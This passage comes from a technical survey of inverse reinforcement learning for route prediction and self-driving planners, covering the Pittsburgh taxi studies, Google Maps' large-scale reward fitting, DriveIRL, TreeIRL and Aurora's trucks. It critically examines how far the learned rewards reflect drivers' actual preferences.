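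Travel time alone predicts drivers' routes poorly. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) cites earlier research in which 102 drivers took 2,517 routes, only 35 per cent of which were the fastest according to commercial planning software. Some drivers may have known about a traffic jam that the software missed, but others probably cared about something besides time. When Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places, no route got more than eight votes at any time of day.

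### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum-entropy IRL on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh in 12 weeks. The road map had over 300,000 segments. They split the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent of them as too short, too noisy or too cyclic. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

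The reward was linear in 22 features: the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed class and on roads with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. Every mile counts once toward a road type and once toward a speed class, so adding a constant to the weight of every road type and subtracting it from the weight of every speed class leaves each route's reward unchanged. This doesn't affect planning, but it makes the fitted weight for a mile of local road, for example, partly arbitrary.

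The fitting program compared each recorded route with a limited set of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones. This made the fitting faster and excluded many routes with loops. Limiting the set also builds in an assumption about which routes matter. If the set leaves out unpaved short cuts, for example, the program cannot learn how much drivers dislike them.

| How the program predicted routes | Distance matched (%) | Trips at least 90% matched (%) |
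|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, from speed classes | 72.4 | 43.1 |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3 | 46.6 |
| Action-by-action model, cheapest route | 77.7 | 50.8 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8 | 53.0 |

All the learned rewards beat the fastest route, and maximum-entropy IRL did best. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the drivers' actual routes was about 2.9 times that of the action-by-action model.

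In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues used a richer reward. They asked the taxi drivers what influenced their choices, and accidents, construction and the time of day scored highest. They added features for the time of day and live traffic reports, and gave every road segment its own term in the reward to capture what the other features missed. The share of distance matched rose to 82.6 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent for the fastest route. Part of this improvement may come from training on 80 per cent of the trips instead of 20.

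Ziebart and colleagues warned that so many features could cause overfitting. If every segment has its own feature, then to match the feature totals, the model must use each segment exactly as often as the drivers did in the training data. They therefore added a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

### Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) took road-specific costs much further. They fitted rewards to 110 million trips and tested them on another 10 million. Their worldwide road graph has 200 million states, each a road segment. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and passed through about 100 segments.

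The engineers made many choices before fitting the reward. They removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS data or were unusually long. Their features included distance, speed limit, road type, surface condition and a travel time predicted from past traffic. They required the reward for every move to be zero or negative, and started the fitting from an existing hand-tuned cost, which was the predicted travel time plus penalties such as those for U-turns and unpaved roads. They also divided the world into regions and fitted a separate reward in each.

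The behavioural model combines two older ones. It assumes that a driver chooses noisily for the first few moves, as in maximum-entropy IRL, and then follows the best route to the destination. With ten noisy moves, the program trained 70 per cent faster than with maximum-entropy IRL and was slightly more accurate.

The table gives the results for car trips in nine test cities. A route counts as exact only if it matches the driver's route on every segment. Overlap is the number of segments the two routes share, divided by the number that appear in either.

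| Reward | Learned parameters worldwide | Exact routes (%) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time | none | 40.3 | 0.66 |
| Hand-tuned cost | none | 42.7 | 0.68 |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5 | 0.70 |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3 | 0.70 |
| Road-specific corrections | 360 million | 49.3 | 0.71 |
| Neural network plus corrections | 360 million | 50.3 | 0.71 |

Worldwide, the full reward raised exact accuracy from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, which Barnes and colleagues report as a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. For mopeds and scooters in the test cities, accuracy rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent.

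Overlap improved much less than exact accuracy. One wrong segment out of 100 makes a route inexact but barely changes the overlap, so part of the gain in exact accuracy probably came from fixing routes that were already nearly right.

The form of the reward affected the score more than the choice among noisy behavioural models did. With the full reward, three such models scored between 49.9 and 50.3 per cent, while maximum margin planning scored 46.8 per cent. Moving from the linear reward to one with road-specific corrections raised the score by almost 4 points.

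### What constrains 360 million parameters

This result is hard to reconcile with the view that a short list of features makes IRL work. The best reward has a separate parameter for every permitted move from one road segment to the next. This parameterization can represent any reward on the road graph, including every form of potential shaping, so the choice of features excludes almost no reward functions.

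Route planning doesn't need to rule out shaping, because shaping changes the cost of every route between two places by the same amount, as in the earlier road example. The planner therefore recommends the same routes under any shaped version of the costs, even for trips that nobody demonstrated. This works because each move has a known outcome, the costs have no discount factor, and Google plans on the same graph that it used for fitting. Exact accuracy is also the same for every shaped version, since it depends only on the recommended route.

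The ban on positive rewards also limits shaping. In the earlier example with h = 1,000 at A, the road from A to D had a cost of −994, which is a positive reward and therefore not allowed. On a two-way street that costs 5 in each direction, h cannot differ by more than 5 between the two ends.

Other errors in the costs do change the recommended routes, but the large number of trips protects against many of these. The 110 million trips contain about 11 billion moves, an average of 30 per parameter. But this average is misleading, because a motorway junction appears in a vast number of trips while a country lane may appear in none.

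A penalty on the absolute size of each correction deals with the country lanes. Every correction starts at zero and moves away only if a better fit to the trips outweighs the penalty. Where the trips provide no evidence, the planner relies on the rest of the reward, which the engineers initialised from the hand-tuned cost. The penalty also favours the shaped version with the smallest corrections, which depends on where the engineers started rather than on the drivers' behaviour.

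The starting point also matters for a more technical reason. Maximum-entropy IRL adds up the exponentials of the rewards of all routes, including routes with loops, and this sum can be infinite even if every reward is negative. Suppose two different loops start and end at the same junction, and each costs c. There are 2ⁿ ways to drive n loops before moving on, and each contributes a factor of exp(−nc). The sum is finite only if 2exp(−c) is less than 1, so c must be greater than about 0.69. Barnes and colleagues proved a general version of this condition. They saw large errors in training when rewards came close to zero, and avoided them by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules. The model with ten noisy moves doesn't have this problem.

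Barnes and colleagues also decided against a much simpler design that would only re-rank the five or so routes Google Maps already suggests. Choosing from so few routes makes a bad recommendation unlikely, but the driver's actual route was often not among them, so no reward could have selected it.

### Preferences and map errors

In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. With the hand-tuned cost, the planner therefore recommended a long, narrow detour. The program learned a large positive correction for the gated segment, and the planner then recommended the road that drivers used.

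The correction at the Nottingham gate improves routes there by repairing an error in the map. In Spokane, the program also learned a large negative correction for a segment that the map wrongly showed as open to cars. Barnes and colleagues found the Spokane case, and another in Syracuse, by looking for the largest corrections in each region. So at least some of the largest values in the learned reward have little to do with drivers' preferences.

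Mixing repairs with preferences can lead to bad routes when the map changes. Suppose the gated road takes 1 minute, the map adds a mistaken penalty of 10 minutes, and the detour takes 4. The correction must then subtract more than 7 minutes for the planner to choose the gated road. If it subtracts 8 and someone later removes the mistaken penalty but leaves the correction in place, the road's total falls to 1 − 8 = −7 minutes. Even if the software raises negative totals to zero, the planner will treat the road as taking no time and may send drivers there when another road is quicker. The engineers would have to refit the reward whenever they fixed the map.

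The segment in Syracuse is occasionally closed. A fixed correction there cannot be right on both open and closed days.

Barnes and colleagues also tested each region's reward in other regions and found that accuracy fell. They attribute this to local preferences, which may well differ, but the maps differ too. A label such as "unpaved" might cover a smooth gravel road in one country and a muddy track in another, and drivers with the same preferences would then produce different weights. The drop in accuracy does not show how much each explanation contributes. Either way, these rewards do not describe what drivers want in general, and Barnes and colleagues cite the drop as a reason not to train in one region and use the result worldwide.

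### Whose preferences the trips record

Barnes and colleagues warn that their program will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences, despite considerable effort to remove noisy and suboptimal trips. People with at least five years' experience curating routing data guided that effort.

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that filtering reduced a collection of over 1.7 million taxi trajectories from Porto to 19,359. The filters excluded trips with loops, missing data or excursions far from the city, and trips that an algorithm could not fit to the road map. Leaving out trips where a driver circles in search of a passenger makes sense, because the driver isn't trying to reach a known destination. But the fitted reward then describes only the drivers and trips that pass the filters.

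The Google trips also all come from people who were using the app's navigation. In their review of this field, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out that a platform partly selected these routes, so they need not reflect what the wider population prefers. Suppose drivers are indifferent between two routes, but 90 per cent follow whatever the app suggests and the rest split evenly. The suggested route then gets 95 per cent of the trips. Under the maximum-entropy rule, its inferred reward is higher by log(95/5), or about 2.9, even though nobody prefers it. This reward would predict trips well as long as the app kept making the same suggestion.

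Traffic can have a similar effect. Barnes and colleagues used fixed predictions of travel time because engineering constraints ruled out live ones. If a main road is jammed every afternoon and the predictions don't reflect this, drivers who avoid the jam will seem to prefer side streets.

### The same models in economics

Transport economists have studied route choice with very similar models. In one of them, *recursive logit*, a driver at s picks the move a with the highest value of r(s, a) + V(s′) plus a random term. The random term stands for whatever the economist cannot observe, and μ measures its typical size. If the random terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, then

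V(s) = μ log Σ exp[(r(s, a) + V(s′)) / μ]

P(a | s) = exp[(r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)) / μ]

where the sum runs over the moves available at s. To get the probability of a whole route, one multiplies the probabilities of its moves. The values at the places in between cancel, much as the numbers h did in the road example. With V = 0 at the destination, this leaves

P(route) = exp[(total reward of the route − V(origin)) / μ]

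When μ = 1, this is exactly Ziebart and colleagues' rule, and exp(V(origin)) is the sum Z. Tran and colleagues give the assumptions under which the two models are equivalent, including that each move has only one possible outcome and that there is no discounting.

Economists are more explicit about what they can learn from the fitted weights. Suppose a minute of travel has a weight of −0.2 and a dollar of toll −0.5. The ratio, in which the unknown scale μ cancels, implies that drivers would pay 40 cents to save a minute, or 24 dollars to save an hour. But this figure is right only if nothing else that drivers care about varies with the toll. If toll roads are also smoother, drivers will seem less bothered by tolls than they are, and the estimated value of their time will be too high.

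Tran and colleagues give several explanations for why a driver might appear to avoid a toll road. She may dislike paying, have to drop off a child on the way, or not know that the road exists. A gap in the GPS record could also make it look as if she avoided a road that she used. A flexible reward can fit her behavior under any of these explanations and predict her route correctly.

Economists have also long worried about overlapping routes. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, suppose one crosses a bridge and the other two use a tunnel, differing only in a side street at the end. Ziebart and colleagues' rule sends two thirds of drivers through the tunnel. If drivers see this as a simple choice between bridge and tunnel, they may split evenly, and the rule can match that split only if the bridge route's reward is higher than each tunnel route's by log 2 (about 0.69). *Generalized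 Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) modifies the entropy in the fitting rule to allow for such correlations between routes, and tests the result on taxi trips. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts from the economists' random terms and fits a reward to vehicle positions detected by sensors on the street network.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the reward is correct. *Estimating Link Flows in Road Networks with Synthetic Trajectory Data Generation* (2022) uses maximum-entropy IRL to generate artificial trips and estimate how much traffic each road carries. The trips only have to be realistic under existing conditions. But a city that wants to predict the effect of a new toll needs to know why drivers choose their routes.

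### Newer route-choice models

In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) made the reward more flexible by letting the reward for each move depend on the destination and other details of the trip. They argue that a driver's preferences may change as the destination gets closer. On taxi data from Shanghai, their neural network predicted routes better than standard economic models, even for destinations missing from the training data.

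This flexibility weakens a useful constraint. When one reward has to serve every destination, trips to the airport help determine the reward for taking a road that also leads to the hospital. If each destination can have its own reward, the program could in principle set the reward for every move to the logarithm of that move's probability, which is the case in Cao and colleagues' theorem where the driver seems to care only about the current action. The program's success with new destinations suggests that it learned something more general. As Tran and colleagues note, this success does not show that the reward would hold in another city or under a different transport policy.

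Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, estimate a separate set of road costs for each trip. Their neural network estimates these costs from the driver's past driving style, the details of the trip and current traffic, and the predicted route is the one with the lowest total cost. They trained and tested it on 131,792 trips. Infinitely many sets of costs give the same lowest-cost route, so they penalised costs that strayed far from observed travel times.

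This anchor also improved prediction. Without it, the average overlap with the driver's route fell from 0.666 to 0.505, a larger drop than Kim and colleagues saw when they removed any other part of the model. They introduced the anchor to fix the scale of the costs, but doubling every cost does not change the lowest-cost route, so the anchor probably also helped by supplying sensible costs for roads the trips revealed little about, as the hand-tuned cost did for Google.

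A version of Zhao and Liang's method reached an overlap of 0.445 on the Seoul data. An older economic model that chooses among ten candidate routes reached 0.527, although Kim and colleagues had to score the two differently.

Kim and colleagues also used their model to predict what three drivers on the same route would do if one road became slower. As they raised the travel time on that road, the model predicted that the first driver would switch routes at 1.5 minutes, another at 6 and the last at 9. A real road closure could test such predictions. Tran and colleagues found little evidence so far on how well learned route-choice models predict responses to actual interventions or transfer from one road network to another.

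Kim and colleagues interpret the fitted costs as the travel times that drivers perceive. One driver took a route of 13.6 minutes when the fastest took 11.5. Under the fitted costs, her route took 17.7 minutes and the fastest one 25.9. On the fastest route, the fitted costs were well above the measured times on a congested motorway slip road and near an interchange where joining and leaving traffic cross paths. They conclude that she perceived both stretches as slower than they were, and that she left the fastest route because of the one near the interchange. But she may have known the true travel times and chosen her route because she disliked changing lanes in heavy traffic. Showing her the measured times could help to separate the two explanations, since she should then switch to the faster route if she had only misjudged the delay.

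## Road tests: scoring trajectories for self-driving vehicles

Besides following a route, a self-driving vehicle has to decide, many times a second, how fast to go and how much room to leave. Researchers first applied IRL to these decisions on highways. In 2015, Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard fitted cost functions to real drivers to reproduce individual styles, such as sporty or relaxed driving. In 2021, Huang, Wu and Lv fitted a linear reward with a handful of hand-designed features to recorded highway traffic, but did not test it on a vehicle.

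*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes the first IRL-based planner to drive a car in dense city traffic. The planner, DriveIRL, comes from Motional, a company that develops self-driving cars. Motional's later planner, TreeIRL, and the software in Aurora's driverless trucks have a similar design. A generator proposes trajectories for the next few seconds, hand-written rules or costs filter out the unsafe ones, and a reward fitted by maximum-entropy IRL ranks the rest. The vehicle starts to follow the top-ranked trajectory, and the process soon repeats.

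### What a ranking can reveal

In a given scene, let T be the set of proposed trajectories. The program fits the reward r with Ziebart and colleagues' rule, applied to this short list instead of all possible trajectories:

P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Σ exp(r(τ′))

where the sum runs over every τ′ in T. This formula is often called a softmax. For any two candidates,

P(τ₁) / P(τ₂) = exp(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂))

so the driver's choices carry information only about differences in reward between trajectories on the same list.

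Suppose the car ahead slows down and the list has three candidates: keep going, slow gently and brake hard. If their rewards are 1, 2 and 0, the formula gives them probabilities of 24, 67 and 9 per cent. Rewards of 101, 102 and 100 give the same probabilities. The driver may hate being stuck behind a slow car, but she is stuck behind it in all three cases, so we cannot infer this from her choice. The ambiguity is harmless because the planner only has to choose between candidates in the same scene.

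If the generator never proposes swerving into the next lane, a reward of −50 for swerving fits the driver's choices exactly as well as +50. This ambiguity is also harmless until an engineer adds swerves to the generator. If the fitted network happens to give a swerve a reward of 10, the car will then swerve. The reward therefore depends on the generator, much as Crusher's fitted costs depended on the planner.

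Potential shaping is less of a problem here than in the proofs. It adds the same amount to every route between two places, but candidate trajectories end at different places and speeds, so most shaping terms would change the predicted choices. However, a trajectory's score combines what the driver likes about the next few seconds with the benefits of where she ends up. Slowing down before a red light could score highly because she enjoys driving slowly or because there is no point in reaching the light sooner.

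Rearranging the softmax shows that the reward equals log P(τ) plus a constant for the scene. This resembles the reward in Cao and colleagues' theorem that makes a demonstrator seem to care only about the current action. Fitting such a reward is close to ordinary imitation, and Motional's researchers describe it as a classification problem. The main difference from copying a driver's steering and braking is that the program must pick from a list that engineers have designed and checked.

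### How DriveIRL makes its list

DriveIRL's generator combines constant accelerations, from braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s², with curves that bring the car back to the centre of its lane. This usually gives 50 to 150 candidate trajectories. They all follow the route, so the learned reward mostly controls the car's speed and its distance from other traffic.

The training data came from skilled human drivers in Las Vegas. Phan-Minh and colleagues were mainly interested in following other vehicles, so they removed recordings in which the driver changed lanes or strayed far from the lane. They kept 182,032 recordings of 11 seconds each, or about 556 hours. One of their videos nevertheless shows DriveIRL changing lanes smoothly on the road. The planned route probably moved to another lane, in which case every candidate trajectory led there and the reward did not affect the choice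 of lane.

A safety filter then checks each candidate against a pessimistic scenario in which every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s², while the car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². The filter rejects the candidate if the distance to the vehicle ahead ever falls below 1.5 metres.

For example, suppose both vehicles are travelling at 10 metres per second and the candidate keeps that speed. The vehicle ahead stops after 10²/(2 × 3.5) = 14.3 metres. The car covers 10 metres in the first second and another 10²/(2 × 2.5) = 20 metres while braking. The gap must therefore be at least 30 − 14.3 + 1.5 = 17.2 metres, or about 1.7 seconds at that speed. The real filter requires a somewhat larger gap because it also limits how quickly braking can increase.

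In 6.2 per cent of the recordings, the human drivers left a gap of less than 1.7 seconds to the vehicle ahead, so the filter can override a preference that the reward has correctly learned. The engineers presumably wanted this, but it means that the car's following distance depends on their choices as well as the drivers' behaviour.

### Deciding which candidate the driver chose

The candidate trajectories almost never include the exact one the human driver took. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore removed the candidates that might be unsafe and treated the remaining one closest to the driver's trajectory as the driver's choice.

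They tested two alternatives in simulation. When they did not remove unsafe candidates, the collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.036. The closest candidate to a safe drive can be unsafe, for instance if the driver stops just behind a car and the candidate stops half a metre further on. When they used the driver's actual trajectory instead of the closest candidate, the comfort score fell from 0.840 to 0.553. They point out that human trajectories come from a different distribution than the generated ones and are not available when the car drives itself. A network can then do well in training by recognising human trajectories, but this does not help it rank a list of only generated ones.

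They also shifted the car's starting position and speed at random during training so the network would learn to recover from small errors. Without these shifts, the rate of tailgating rose from 0.015 to 0.055. Each of these choices had a large effect on how the car drove, though none concerns what drivers want.

### The six features

The reward is a neural network with about 88,700 parameters that takes six hand-designed features of each candidate trajectory as input. Two of these features require a prediction of where other road users will go. For most cars, the prediction comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how a driver follows the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians are predicted to keep their current velocity.

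Phan-Minh and colleagues removed each feature in turn, retrained the network and tested it in 1,000 simulated scenarios, apparently without the safety filter. Deviation in the table is the average distance in metres from the human driver's position, with a penalty for pointing in a different direction. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes.

| Feature removed | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort score | Deviation |
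|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.840 | 2.29 |
| Time to collision | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.790 | 2.68 |
| Own speed, and distance and speed of the road user ahead | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.817 | 2.83 |
| Maximum jerk | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.825 | 2.20 |
| Maximum sideways acceleration | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.821 | 2.30 |
| Continuity with the past second of driving | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.697 | 2.91 |
| Speed relative to the limit | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.809 | 2.48 |

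Without the time-to-collision feature, the car hit something in about 55 scenarios instead of one. The other collision counts differ by four scenarios or fewer, and differences that small could be chance.

The size of this effect is a little surprising, because the network still had the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, and dividing the distance by the speed gives a rough time to collision. But the removed feature also covers vehicles about to cut in from the side, and it gives the network the result of that division directly. The experiment does not show which of these two differences mattered more, or how many of the 55 collisions the safety filter would have prevented.

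The recordings contain 556 hours of competent driving and presumably very few near-collisions. In Zhou and Li's grid experiment, demonstrations without failures left the learner unable to identify unsafe cells. DriveIRL has an advantage because its generator proposes bad trajectories in every scene. If a stationary car is ahead, the proposals include speeding up towards it. The driver did something else, so the fitting lowers the reward for speeding up. The time-to-collision feature then lets the network generalise this penalty to other scenes.

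### DriveIRL against simple rules

Phan-Minh and colleagues compared DriveIRL with two planners that use no learning. One used the Intelligent Driver Model to set the car's speed, and the other kept the car in its lane at a constant speed. The table gives the results for 3,000 new scenarios.

| Planner | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort score | Progress score | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
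| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.815 | 0.971 | 2.20 |
| DriveIRL alone | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.830 | 0.986 | 2.35 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.898 | 0.987 | 4.48 |
| Constant speed | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.992 | 0.902 | 3.96 |

The clearest benefit of the learned reward was more human-like driving. The car deviated from the human driver about half as much as the Intelligent Driver Model did. Its collision rate was only slightly lower than the model's, and its comfort score was worse. The filter seems to have further reduced collisions and tailgating, while slightly reducing comfort and progress.

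The collision figures should be read with some caution, because the other vehicles in the simulation repeat their recorded movements whatever the self-driving car does. If the car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the vehicle behind drives into it. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore counted only collisions at the front of the car.

The DriveIRL paper also tested whether the trajectory generator limited how closely the system could match the human driver. Over six seconds, the candidate closest to the human trajectory deviated from it by 0.31 on average, while the candidate that DriveIRL chose deviated by 1.22. With a better ranking of the same candidates, DriveIRL's choice could therefore have been closer to the human trajectory. Some of the gap may be unavoidable, since two careful drivers would not brake in exactly the same way.

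The road test took place on the Las Vegas Strip, with an operator ready to take over. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. The operator had to take over in certain areas, such as construction zones, and took over twice more because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only in the areas that required it. This is weak evidence for the filter, because even if the filter made no difference, there was about a one in five chance of no undesired behaviour in 6.9 miles.

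### TreeIRL: searching for better candidates

Most of DriveIRL's candidate trajectories are unsuitable in any given scene because they speed up or slow down too much. Sometimes the safety filter rejects all the reasonable ones. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaced the generator with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The search simulates sequences of actions and spends more time on those that have scored well so far.

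TreeIRL controls only the car's speed. It assumes that the car is on the centre line of its lane and leaves small steering corrections to other software. The search looks eight seconds ahead and picks one of five levels of jerk for each half second. That makes 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, possible sequences, and the search tries a few hundred of them in about 10 milliseconds.

The search needs its own reward to compare sequences, and Tomov and colleagues wrote it by hand. Its ten terms, which use six different weights, penalise jerk, acceleration, departures from the speed limit, collisions, running red lights, getting too close and stopping too far back. For example, the penalty for driving 5 metres per second below the speed limit is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 per step, while the penalty for hitting the car ahead at a relative speed of 5 metres per second is 10 × 5² = 250. The second penalty is 500 times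 the first, a ratio that was not learned from any driver's behaviour.

The search passes 100 trajectories to the learned reward, starting with those from the branches it visited most often. Many of these trajectories probably begin the same way. Tomov and colleagues say that the search determines the general behaviour, such as slowing down, and the learned reward determines a human-like version of it, such as slowing down gradually. The learned reward therefore has much less influence on the driving than it did in DriveIRL, and errors in it can do less harm.

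They fitted it to 1,360 hours of expert driving. To find the candidate closest to the driver's trajectory, they gave differences in speed five times the usual weight and counted later moments much less than early ones. They counted later moments less partly because a driver may be responding to something nobody could have predicted eight seconds earlier, such as a traffic light turning green.

### What the learned reward added to the search

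Tomov and colleagues tested TreeIRL against the search alone, which follows the trajectory it ranks highest. They also tested a newer version of DriveIRL, with and without a safety filter.

In 7,051 simulated scenarios from Las Vegas, the learned reward made little difference to the search. The collision rate was 0.01 and the comfort score 0.98 with or without it. The car's average distance from the human driver's position fell only from 3.82 to 3.75 metres, and the car made slightly less progress. The benefit was larger in 134 difficult scenarios in which another vehicle suddenly cut in. The collision rate in these fell from 0.31 to 0.19, or about 16 fewer collisions.

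The differences were much larger on public roads. Tomov and colleagues drove about 536 miles in and around Las Vegas, half of them with TreeIRL. A safety driver took over whenever the car seemed unsafe, and the test team noted any jerky or overly slow driving. The takeover counts in the table are calculated from the rates they report.

| Road result | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
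|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven autonomously | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Safety takeovers | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
| Miles per report of slow driving | over 115.8 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 134.2 |
| Miles per report of jerky driving | 2.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 13.4 |
| Miles per harsh braking event, from vehicle data | 8.9 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 9.6 |
| Miles per sudden tap of the brakes, from vehicle data | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

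The comparison between TreeIRL and the search alone is the best road evidence for the learned reward, because both planners used the same search and the same software to smooth the chosen trajectory. The car went more than twice as far between takeovers with the learned reward. If the learned reward had made no difference and the two planners had faced similar traffic, there would have been about a 2 per cent chance of a result this favourable.

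The effect on comfort is less clear. The test team reported jerky driving almost five times less often with the learned reward. But in the vehicle data, sudden taps of the brakes were almost as frequent as before and harsh braking improved only slightly, although mild discomfort from braking was about half as frequent. The team's reports were subjective, so expectations may have influenced them if the members knew which planner was driving. The learned reward may also have made the car smoother in ways that people notice but the measurements didn't capture.

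Takeovers also depend on the safety driver's judgement. Tomov and colleagues replayed takeovers in simulation and found that many would not have ended in a collision. They argue that takeovers are still useful because they reflect how safe a passenger would feel. This is reasonable, but a reward fitted to make a car drive like a person might reduce takeovers simply by making the car look more familiar to the safety driver.

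DriveIRL's results depended heavily on its list of candidate trajectories. Its two versions used the same learned reward, and the one with the safety filter had just over a fifth as many takeovers per mile. But it also drove too slowly more often and was less comfortable. Tomov and colleagues think the filter sometimes left so few trajectories that even the best one was poor.

Tomov and colleagues report that TreeIRL was close to a hundred times safer than DriveIRL on the road. This holds for takeovers to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, which DriveIRL needed every 2.6 miles and TreeIRL never needed in 268 miles. For safety takeovers of all kinds, the ratio is about 12. The two planners used different software to smooth their trajectories, so the new generator may not account for all of the improvement. The team had tried both smoothing systems with DriveIRL and with the search alone, and gave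 TreeIRL the one that suited the search.

DriveIRL did worse here than in 2022. Tomov and colleagues consider the results consistent with the earlier two takeovers in 8.8 miles, but the new rate implies about six takeovers over that distance. Short road tests can easily make a planner look better or worse than it is.

None of these tests shows that the ranking had to come from IRL. The search gives jerk a small weight, so a simple rule that picks the smoothest of its 100 trajectories might have achieved some of the same improvement. Crusher's engineers compared their learned costs with hand-tuned ones on the same vehicle. The equivalent test here would use a hand-tuned score to choose from TreeIRL's list.

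Tomov and colleagues suggest the more ambitious step of replacing the ten hand-written terms in the search with a learned reward. This would be a much harder test of the reward, because the search would try many strange sequences of actions that no driver would consider, and would favour any that the reward scored too highly.

### Aurora's trucks

The company Aurora runs driverless freight trucks in the southern United States. In *AI Alignment*, Bagnell (2024) explains how its software chooses what to do. Bagnell, who earlier worked on maximum margin planning and the Crusher trials, lists maximum-entropy IRL and *Learning to Search* as the core techniques.

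The software proposes a broad set of possible behaviours and ranks them many times a second. It leaves out trajectories that a truck could not physically follow. Engineers also write *invariants*, rules that must always hold, such as that the truck does not leave the roadway. Many cover rare events, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway. Skilled drivers may never have met such a situation, so their demonstrations could be missing or wrong. Bagnell argues that learning a rule from data is slow, expensive and prone to error when engineers can write it down.

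For more ordinary driving, the program learns a reward that makes expert drivers' behaviour as probable as possible. Aurora wants its trucks to be predictable to other road users, which is hard to achieve with fixed rules. Bagnell notes that reward and probability are equivalent in the maximum-entropy model. By this account, the reward is meant to predict what a good driver would do and need not explain why.

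Aurora also has people label virtual tests where demonstrations are unavailable or not informative enough. Bagnell relates this to learning from preferences, in which a person says which of two options is better. If expert drivers never face a choice between braking hard and moving onto the shoulder, for instance, a labeller can still say which is better in a simulated emergency. The resulting reward reflects the labellers' judgement as well as the drivers' behaviour.

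Aurora began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. By that October, its trucks had driven 100,000 miles without a driver, with "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions", according to its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). In February 2026, Aurora (2026) announced an expansion to ten routes, including one of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix. In October 2026, it reported more than 500,000 driverless miles in total, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?*, which puts the fleet at 30 trucks before a planned expansion. Aurora expected to have 200 trucks operating by the end of the year, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*.

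This is far more driving than in Motional's tests, and most of it was done without anyone at the controls. Someone still rode in the cab on at least some trips, since Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) presents operation without a "partner-requested observer" as a feature of its next trucks.

The collision record is encouraging but limited. Even if the trucks caused no collisions in 100,000 miles, the true rate could be as high as three per 100,000 miles (at 95 per cent confidence). The record also leaves out any collisions that Aurora attributes to someone else. The Truck Safety Coalition, which opposed a recent regulatory exemption for driverless trucks, complained of "such a scarcity of information" about the technology.

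The record contains even less information about the learned reward. The trucks run on routes that Aurora has mapped in advance, with hand-written rules for many of the most dangerous situations. A poor reward might therefore cause awkward merging and unnecessary braking without causing a collision. Bagnell's account does not list the reward's features, give the amount of training data or compare the learned ranking with a simpler one. Aurora could make that comparison in simulation by keeping the proposals and invariants fixed and replacing only the reward. Driving more miles with the complete system would not show how much the learned reward improves on a simpler one.

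## Laboratory trials: robot arms learning from demonstration

Motional's and Aurora's planners rank trajectories from a list that engineers designed for roads. Robot arms have no comparable list of movements to consider. If an arm with seven joints moves for five seconds at 20 steps per second, its trajectory consists of 700 numbers. Even if each number had only ten possible values, there would be 10⁷⁰⁰ possible trajectories.

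In *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (2013), Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues built a list from the demonstrations instead. Their cost was a weighted sum of terms that engineers had chosen, and a program learned the weights. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Inverse Optimal Control* pictures one demonstration, in which a person guides the arm by hand to grasp a flashlight. Kalakrishnan and colleagues used the method to choose among the many arm postures that put the hand in the same place, and to plan whole movements for grasping. They reported that it outperformed earlier algorithms on problems with many joints.

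### Comparing a demonstration with its neighbours

Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016), in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, used the same method to predict how people reach for objects, and explain how it works. For each demonstration i, the program generates random variations that are still smooth movements. It then chooses the weights w that minimise

−Σᵢ log [exp(−w · Φᵢ) / Σₛ exp(−w · Φᵢₛ)]

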